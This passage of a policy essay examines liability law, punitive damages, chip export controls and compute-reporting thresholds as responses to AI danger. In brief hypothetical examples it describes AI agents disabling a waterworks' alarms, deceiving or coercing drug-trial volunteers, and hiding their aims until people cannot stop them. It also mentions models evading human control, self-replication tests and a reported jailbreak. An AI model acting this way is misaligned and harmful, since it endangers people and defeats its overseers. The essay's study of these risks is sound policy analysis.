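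EU legislators rewrote the definition of a product to cover a danger that the old text handled badly, which counts against a strong claim that ready-made solutions determine which dangers are defined as problems. But they did so by revising a law that was almost forty years old, while the separate law designed for AI failed. The theory would predict this outcome, although the Commission's general wish to cut regulation in 2025 could explain the failure equally well.

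### Catastrophes and limited assets

In the earlier example, a water company's AI agent disabled the alarms and cut off a hospital. Under product liability, injured patients could sue the agent's developer without showing that anyone intended the agent to do this. The main limit of product liability is that it requires an identified victim and a completed injury. If an engineer restores the water in time, the patients have no claim, although the agent was just as dangerous. Public authorities have other ways to sue, as California did in November 2026 over a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

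The patients might also struggle to prove a defect. Where the law requires a reasonable alternative design, they would have to show how the developer could have built an agent that left the alarms alone. Researchers may not know how to do that reliably for the most capable systems. Under a related defence in the EU directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence only under certain conditions.

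Liability also gives firms too little reason to prevent the largest harms, those that exceed what they could pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would find it worthwhile to spend up to $1 billion to remove the risk. But a firm worth $50 billion can't pay more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million, or 5% of the expected cost. The threat of lawsuits therefore wouldn't give the firm sufficient reason to spend $60 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even though society's expected net gain would be $940 million.

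The largest technology companies are worth far more than $50 billion, and the gap would disappear for a company that could pay $1 trillion. But market value isn't cash, and much of it would vanish after such a disaster. Character.AI, once valued at $1 billion, ran out of money with debts thousands of times smaller than the harm in this example.

American law has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Since 1957 a federal statute has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and later amendments made them share the cost of a serious accident. The statute also caps their total liability, which leaves part of the risk with the public. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the EU directive contains a similar scheme. If a ready-made tool were enough to bring a danger onto the agenda, legislators would probably have used this one more.

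### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't make a defendant pay enough after a catastrophe, so Weil wants them to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them suffer lasting harm. The developer would compensate them for their injuries and also pay for the much greater harm it had risked by releasing a system that would act this way. Such cases are near misses because the catastrophe didn't happen, but a court can act only after somebody has been injured.

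A simplified calculation shows how this could close the gap. Suppose the system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same flaw. If courts award $10 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, which a firm worth $50 billion can pay, the developer's expected payment is 0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion. This equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. Weil would also adjust the award according to how much the precautions against small accidents reduce the risk of large ones.

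Weil also proposes that courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. Another of Weil's proposals is that legislators require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to examine the risk, though none could pay $1 trillion.

American law on punitive damages is a serious obstacle. Most states award them only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that legislators would probably have to change that. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the victims of the small accident received $10 million in compensation, punitive damages of $10 billion would be a thousand times that amount. In 1993 the Court did uphold punitive damages of more than 500 times the compensation, partly because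 the defendant's scheme could have done far greater harm. But that potential harm was mainly to the party that sued, and in 2007 the Court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.

Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award in the example would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Companies would have a strong reason to conceal small accidents or settle quickly. Character.AI, for example, settled with Garcia before any jury heard the case.

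Finally, the method works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a small accident were 1 in 50, the award would have to be $50 billion, the firm's entire value. If the chance were any lower, the firm could not pay the required award. In this example, a small accident therefore has to be at least twenty times as likely as the catastrophe. That may be true of clumsy systems that make frequent mistakes, but it is much less likely for a system that can hide its aims until people can no longer stop it. Such a system might leave no earlier victim to sue.

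## Export controls: AI danger as a rival's access to chips

Export controls let a government decide in advance which foreigners may have a product, whereas people hurt by a chatbot can sue only after the harm has happened. In October 2022 the United States applied these controls to the chips that companies use to train AI models, and it described the danger as China's access to those chips.

### Lists, licences and the Cold War

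The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each type of item a number and a technical description. A company that wants to sell a machine abroad checks whether the machine fits a description and, if so, whether items with that number need a licence for the buyer's country. If they do, the company applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it.

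Other rules depend on the buyer or the intended use. Under end-use rules, a company may need a licence even for ordinary goods if it knows they will help to build a missile. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. BIS can also tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular sale needs a licence. The foreign direct product rules extend American law to some goods made elsewhere. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American equipment or software, the United States may require a licence to send that chip to China.

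Congress passed the Export Control Act in 1949, and the United States and its allies soon set up a committee in Paris, known as CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. The system was meant to preserve a military lead. In the 1980s, a Japanese company caused a scandal by selling the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers.

Computers were on export control lists for decades, and officials used speed to decide which ones were sensitive. Such limits go out of date quickly. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer surrounded by tanks, because it was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under American export rules.

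### Looking for a part of AI to control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 told the government to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies that mattered to national security. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Requests Comments Emerging Technology Controls* (2018) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then set controls on them. In its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published that November, BIS asked the public how to choose the technologies and listed artificial intelligence among the candidates. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments* (2018) described the exercise as a search for "undefined emerging technologies for non-specific national security concerns". The government had the power to impose controls and was openly looking for technologies to use it on. But there was already a general worry about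 China, whose government had announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

AI is hard to control because much of it is code that anyone can download. In January 2020, the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady suggested in *A Needle in the Artificial Intelligence Technology Stack* that export controls could target the hardware instead.

A month later, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) assessed the options for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It argued that controls on general AI software would fail because companies already gave the software away. They would also hurt American researchers by making it harder for them to share their work than for everyone else. Existing law covered software and data with specific military uses.

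Flynn thought the best target for export controls was the equipment that makes advanced chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94% of that market, and a single company made the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, a few dozen a year at $116 million each. Flynn opposed broad controls on the chips themselves unless equipment controls came first. After the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China designed its own, and the finished machine was the world's fastest for two years.

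Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, gave policymakers a simple account of AI in the center's August 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Buchanan wrote that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". GPT-3, for example, combined about 540 gigabytes of filtered text, an algorithm with 175 billion adjustable numbers, and days of calculation on powerful computers. A companion article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, argued that policymakers paid a lot of attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, and neglected computing power, or "compute".

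Compute is also the easiest of the three to control. People can easily copy data and algorithms, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few factories can make. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, by another CSET analyst, Saif Khan, recommended export controls on the "chokepoints" in chip production and listed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips.

### Whether the concern or the tool came first

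BIS (in its notice), Abdelhady and Flynn, unlike some of the others, start from export controls and ask which part of AI the controls could work on. Flynn states the danger, that democracies might lose their lead in AI, in one sentence and spends most of the paper on which controls would be effective. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute went further by listing policy levers the US government already had, including export controls, with a column of "potential motives for use".

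Neither Buchanan nor Flynn is a good example of someone devoted to a policy tool. Buchanan starts from the technology and mentions other problems with it, including bias and a lack of transparency, and Flynn rejected most of the controls in the paper.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, started from the concern that the United States might fall behind in a technology with military uses. Its final report in March 2021 recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and working with Japan and the Netherlands to keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. A different chapter discussed whether soldiers and officials could trust AI systems, and mostly recommended testing and research. In September 2020, three organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI had sent the commission their *Comments on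 the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The commission therefore probably did not link export controls to China only because nobody had told it about other dangers.

Most plausibly, rivalry with China came first, then the search for something to control, and then the definition of AI as a matter of compute. Export controls gave analysts a reason to pay more attention to chips, which customs officers can stop at a border.

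Some of the analysts soon had a chance to act on their ideas. Buchanan, Khan and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in 2021. In *Ben Buchanan on AI*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls arriving with many hypotheses about AI already formed.

### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which restricted exports of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Wiley's *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, BIS considered the matter urgent and so didn't use the 2018 procedure for emerging technologies, which requires public comment first. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as a reversal of nearly 30 years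 of trade policy. Three weeks before the release, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

BIS justified the controls partly by warning that China was quickly developing supercomputers with military uses, and that such machines improve data analysis, including through AI, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Wiley also lists weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among BIS's reasons. All of these are misuse by a foreign government whose AI does what that government wants, so BIS could have made the same case even if AI never behaved unexpectedly.

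The rule used most of the available techniques. BIS added entries to the control list, including 3A090 for chips, as DLA Piper explained. It extended the rules on foreign-made goods to stop factories in Taiwan from supplying the same chips. It also restricted sales of other items for use in Chinese supercomputers. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* also lists limits on what American citizens and residents could do for China's chip industry.

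### Why the A100 needed a licence and the A800 didn't

Under entry 3A090, a chip needed a licence only if it met two criteria, one for how fast it calculates and the other for how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

To get the calculation score, one multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with. The limit was 4,800. The A100, a chip by the American company Nvidia, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

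312 × 16 = 4,992

This was just above the limit. Multiplying by the bit length keeps the score from depending too much on the type of number. The A100 performs twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, 624 trillion a second, so its score is again 4,992 (624 × 8).

The limit for data transfer was 600 gigabytes a second, which the A100 also reached. Transfer speed matters because developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Nvidia designed the A800 for China to stay below the limit. It matched the A100's calculating speed and its score of 4,992 but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second, so it didn't need a licence.

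Training could be only slightly slower on A800s than on A100s. Suppose a group of A100s spends 90 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 10 exchanging results. With A800s, the exchange would take 15 milliseconds, so each step would take 105 milliseconds instead of 100, or 5% longer. CSIS reports that BIS later said the slightly weaker chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

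Neither number measures how a model behaves. An A100 scores 4,992 whether its owner uses it to train a weather model or an agent that will switch off a waterworks' alarms. A Chinese hospital needed a licence to buy A100s for reading X-rays, while a company in California could use them to train that agent without a licence.

### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer speed from the test, so the A800 needed a licence too. It also introduced "performance density", a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have sold the same computing power as several small chips, each below the limit. Some less powerful chips needed a licence if their performance density was high enough.

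Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the controls began for chips of its density. The H20 was much slower at training models than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory made it good at running trained ones.

BIS substantially changed its export controls within a year, in response to Nvidia's chip designs rather than any new understanding of what AI might do.

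### From chips to models

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list. Developers would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to most countries if training it had taken at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public.

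It also divided the world into three groups for chip sales. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries such as China and Russia remained almost entirely excluded. Harithas (2025), of CSIS, objected that the middle group might join together in a "Third Way" rather than choose between American and Chinese technology.

The control on weights was the closest that export law had come to covering AI models in general, but whether a model needed a licence depended on how much computation was used to train it, regardless of how it behaved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export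 Controls Directive”* (2026).

A year later the same administration applied export controls to two AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, which it had held back because of the model's hacking abilities. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

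The government seems to have been worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had learned of a method to make Fable 5 find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls.

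But Lutnick's letter warned of a different danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026). A jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, but export law applies to the spy, so a worry about weak safeguards became, at least on paper, a worry about foreigners. This is some of the strongest evidence for the solution-first account, because a concern seems to have changed within days to suit an available tool.

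Another explanation is that the government was targeting Anthropic, and Just Security notes speculation to that effect. Relations between the two had broken down earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Even if that was the motive, officials still needed a legal power to issue the order. Just Security says the order was probably an "is-informed" letter under the 2018 Act, and calls its breadth unprecedented. It adds that Commerce may have no option but to use such private orders unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI.

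The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with officials on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Officials had thus used an export law to obtain promises about safeguards at home. But the promises were about security and malicious users, and Lutnick's summary includes nothing about what the models might do on their own.

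### Chip sales and Congress

Policy on chips changed direction several times after the diffusion rule. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Former officials called the reversal "a strategic misstep", while Phenomenal World (2025) suggested that the administration's theory of competition with China had changed. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, a dependence Flynn had also thought worth preserving.

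In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, a condition that doesn't make the chip any less useful to an army. BIS issued a rule in January 2026 letting it consider such sales case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit that the A100 had barely exceeded.

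Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to these companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that this came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former executive of a Singapore-based data centre company. It also came just before Trump met President Xi Jinping of China, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Chip rental was already known about, so the timing probably had more to do with politics than with the availability of policy tools.

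Bloomberg reported that Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). After its board reinstated Huang, the company also promised to require firms that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

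Congress wants to leave the president less choice. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews four bills to tighten the controls. The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act and two other export bills into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

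Export controls were available to every administration in this period, so their availability can't explain why officials kept tightening and loosening them. Trade talks, Nvidia's revenue and a scandal explain those changes better. The solution-first account is better at explaining why the terms of the debate stayed the same. Supporters and opponents of each sale argued about how much computing power China should have, and hardly ever about whether anyone could control what the chips would produce.

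### Whether chip controls make AI safer

Some supporters think export controls make AI safer by buying time. If Chinese developers are further behind, American companies can take longer to test a model before releasing it. But according to the summary of Buchanan's interview, leadership in compute buys the United States "time, not safety". If controls increased an American company's lead from six months to twelve, for example, the company could spend the extra six months looking for signs of misalignment or training its next model.

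Controls might also help with a later agreement. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous training, each would want to check that the other was complying. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, which they can't do with algorithms, and they could use export licences and location checks to find out where many of the chips were. Washington could also offer China more chips in return for safety commitments. CSET has argued for using American leverage over chips to promote beneficial uses of AI.

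Smuggling weakens both arguments. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because the controls are hard to enforce. It also criticises the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade without thinking enough about where AI is heading.

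Other critics object to the idea of a race. Feith, a former American official who supports the controls, calls compute "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race". If the danger is losing, anything that slows an American company looks dangerous, including caution. CSET itself had warned in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report with the Bipartisan Policy Center, that competition could push countries to deploy "untested and poorly understood systems" and so cause accidents. The Middle East Institute points out that policymakers haven't agreed on what the end of the race would be, so no lead is ever clearly large enough to let a company slow down.

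The critics seem right about how the race defines the danger. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule supports them, since Commerce removed a control on powerful models in the name of American innovation. It is less clear that chip controls make companies more reckless, because American developers also compete with each other and would do so even if China had no chips.

The case for buying time is reasonable, but it depends on what American companies do with the time. The order against Anthropic could influence that only because the company had foreign users. A developer that trains a model in the United States and lets only Americans use it there exports nothing, so it doesn't need a licence however the model behaves.

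## Compute reporting: AI danger as the size of a training run

In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to tell the government about very large training runs, even if they exported nothing. The requirement lasted about a year.

Compute reporting is harder than the other tools to explain as a solution that existed before the problem it was attached to. Many of the people who promoted it were already worried about losing control of AI systems, and they wanted something that a government could count.

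### How to count a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. For a language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model does two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

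OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The run therefore took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.2 × 10^23 operations. A model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens needs about 300 times as many:

6 × 10^12 × 16.7 × 10^12 ≈ 10^26

A training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in early 2024, and one of 10^25 cost about $10 million, according to *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so they can calculate the number of operations before training starts. That number doesn't depend on what the tokens are about, so a trillion tokens of recipes add as much to it as a trillion tokens of hacking manuals.

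### From dangerous abilities to a number

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential argument for counting compute. Its 24 authors came from universities, research centres and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each person, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation".

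Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set and enforce safety standards for these models and require developers to report what they were building. They thought regulators should act early because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to keep released models from causing harm, and copies spread quickly.

Early regulation is hard to draft because a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. An appendix to the paper considers several ways of deciding in advance which models to cover. Experts could keep a list of dangerous abilities, but they wouldn't know which training runs would produce them. A law could instead cover any model likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe, but a better algorithm or dataset might make a new model dangerous even if it looked weaker. The simplest option was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more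 than a set amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations.

Such a threshold is objective, developers know beforehand whether they will cross it, and anyone who can pay for that much compute can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Someone could also take a public model trained with just less compute than the threshold and train it further. The paper did not firmly recommend any of these options.

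This is close to the order that textbooks describe. Compute was introduced to solve a drafting problem, but it changed what a regulator would ask. Anderljung and colleagues worried about models that might deceive the people in charge of them, while a compute threshold only requires the regulator to find out how many operations the training took.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or talent

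Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest case for the tool. Six of the 19 authors had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argue that four properties make compute a good target for governments:

- It is detectable. A group of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and large data centres can cover several football fields.
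- It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but can't measure the talent of a research team in the same way.
- It comes from few suppliers. One company manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

A satellite photograph may show a data centre but not what its computers are doing. To find that out, a government would need the owner to monitor its customers and report on them.

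Sastry and colleagues include misalignment among AI's dangers and warn that mismanaging such risks could lead to human extinction. Yet the four properties have nothing to do with misalignment in particular, since compute would be just as easy to detect and count if every AI system were perfectly obedient. They also suggest using compute policy for very different purposes, such as sharing AI development more evenly between countries, changing the overall pace of progress, or building a joint international AI project, though they disagreed about which of these would be desirable. One would expect an instrument constituency to propose this many uses for a single tool.

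But the authors don't seem especially attached to the tool. They devote a section to its risks, including to privacy and the concentration of power. They call training compute only a "high-level proxy" for what a model can do, and they expect better measurements of AI's abilities to allow better-targeted policies. Most of them would presumably give up compute thresholds before their concern about dangerous AI. That makes them more like an epistemic community, whose members share a diagnosis, than a group committed to one remedy.

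### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order covered subjects ranging from immigration to privacy, and section 4.2 contained its main requirement for AI developers. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or planning to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their measures to protect the model's weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

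The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of the dangers: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight". A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

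Nobody could apply that definition just by looking at a training plan, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose its own. Developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, so a month would be more realistic.

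For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of genes and proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots. At about six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters, which is very large for its kind, would need 6 × 10^23 operations to learn from a trillion tokens. According to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 by February 2024, but one biological model appeared to have passed the lower threshold.

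The order thus adjusted the number to suit the danger of biological weapons, but not the danger of models that might evade human control. The second adjustment would have been hard to make, because biological sequences are easy to recognise in training data, whereas no particular kind of data reliably identifies a model that will deceive people.

### The people who carried the idea to the White House

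Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, advised the White House on AI when it prepared the order. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, was by then running RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the military. A hostile letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) claims RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially section 4. RAND's spokesperson said the organisation had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

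Within this network, Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, funded CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI and some of RAND's work. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes Buchanan as having "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

All this is good evidence that a network carried the idea into government. It is weaker evidence of an instrument constituency, because the foundation was concerned with AI's dangers and paid for work on many remedies besides compute reporting.

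### What the defence statute changed

A president can't normally require private companies to hand over information without a law that allows it, and Congress hadn't passed one for AI. The order therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence.

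The order's three dangers closely resemble three of the four in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Both documents describe models evading human control "through means of" deception and obfuscation (the order has "or" instead of "and"). The order added radiological and nuclear weapons to the biological and chemical ones, and defence officials usually group these four together. It also left disinformation off its list, although its opening paragraph mentions it as one of AI's harms to society.

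The statute may explain that omission. It defines national defence as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and a few related matters, and false stories about an election don't easily fit any of these. But a hostile state's propaganda might count as homeland security, and the White House also had reason to avoid a fight over free speech. The statute's wording alone can't show which reason mattered.

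More surprisingly, the evasion of human control stayed on the list. Defence production law had not usually covered it, so a strong solution-first account would predict its removal. Researchers worried about it seem to have got it into the order despite the statute.

Another part of section 4.2 gives clearer evidence that the available law affected how officials described the danger. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Its legal basis was a different statute, which gives the president economic powers in a national emergency, and an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order accordingly described the danger as models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The provisional threshold was again 10^26 operations. The order treated a run of that size as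 a possible source of weapons, cyberattacks and lost control if an American company carried it out, but only of cyberattacks if a foreign customer did.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, traces the term "dual-use" to controls on technologies such as nuclear power and virus research, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. It says the order uses compute much as nuclear rules use fissile material, as a sign that something needs watching. Civil rights and labour groups objected that the order's most concrete category covered only national security. The order left surveillance, discrimination and working conditions to weaker provisions.

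### From safety report to industrial survey

Commerce gave the job to BIS, the agency that runs export controls. BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and on 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have told BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of about 5,000 hours a year. It left biological models to a separate survey.

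To justify the rule under the Defense Production Act, BIS had to explain why the defence industry needed this information. It first cited the use of AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and satellites. BIS said the government needed to know how many companies were developing powerful models so that it could decide whether to "stimulate development". The government needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon might cause an accident. It also needed to know whether hostile states could disable the models or use them to develop weapons.

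BIS did ask about tests of whether a model could copy itself, an ability that could help it escape human control. But it asked in a passage about preparing for foreign adversaries and non-state actors who might use such models. The worry about what a model might do on its own had become part of a worry about misuse by enemies. The first purpose BIS mentions for the reports is deciding whether AI development needed encouragement, even though some of the researchers who promoted reporting wanted governments to be able to slow dangerous development.

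This is strong evidence that a legal tool can change the official definition of a problem, but not that officials had stopped caring about safety. In its public announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would help ensure that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". Lawyers drafting a rule under a defence statute have to write about defence, whatever their own reasons for wanting the rule, and officials might have asked developers much the same questions under another law.

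The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the revoking order's title as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The Defense Production Act was still available, so the reporting duty ended because of an election rather than a change in the supply of policy tools.

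### What the number misses

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, was one of 24 listed authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, though contributors were listed even if they did not necessarily agree with all of it. A year later Hooker published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail.

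One of Hooker's examples is Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. The following year, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed it. Developers trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 7.2 × 10^23, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. Better data and longer training compensated for Llama's smaller size.

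Progress of this kind makes a fixed threshold less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 takes an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^25, three years later. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested a threshold that falls over time. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, a pace that multiplies it by 64 in three years. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous small models and cover a growing number of large models that are no longer unusual.

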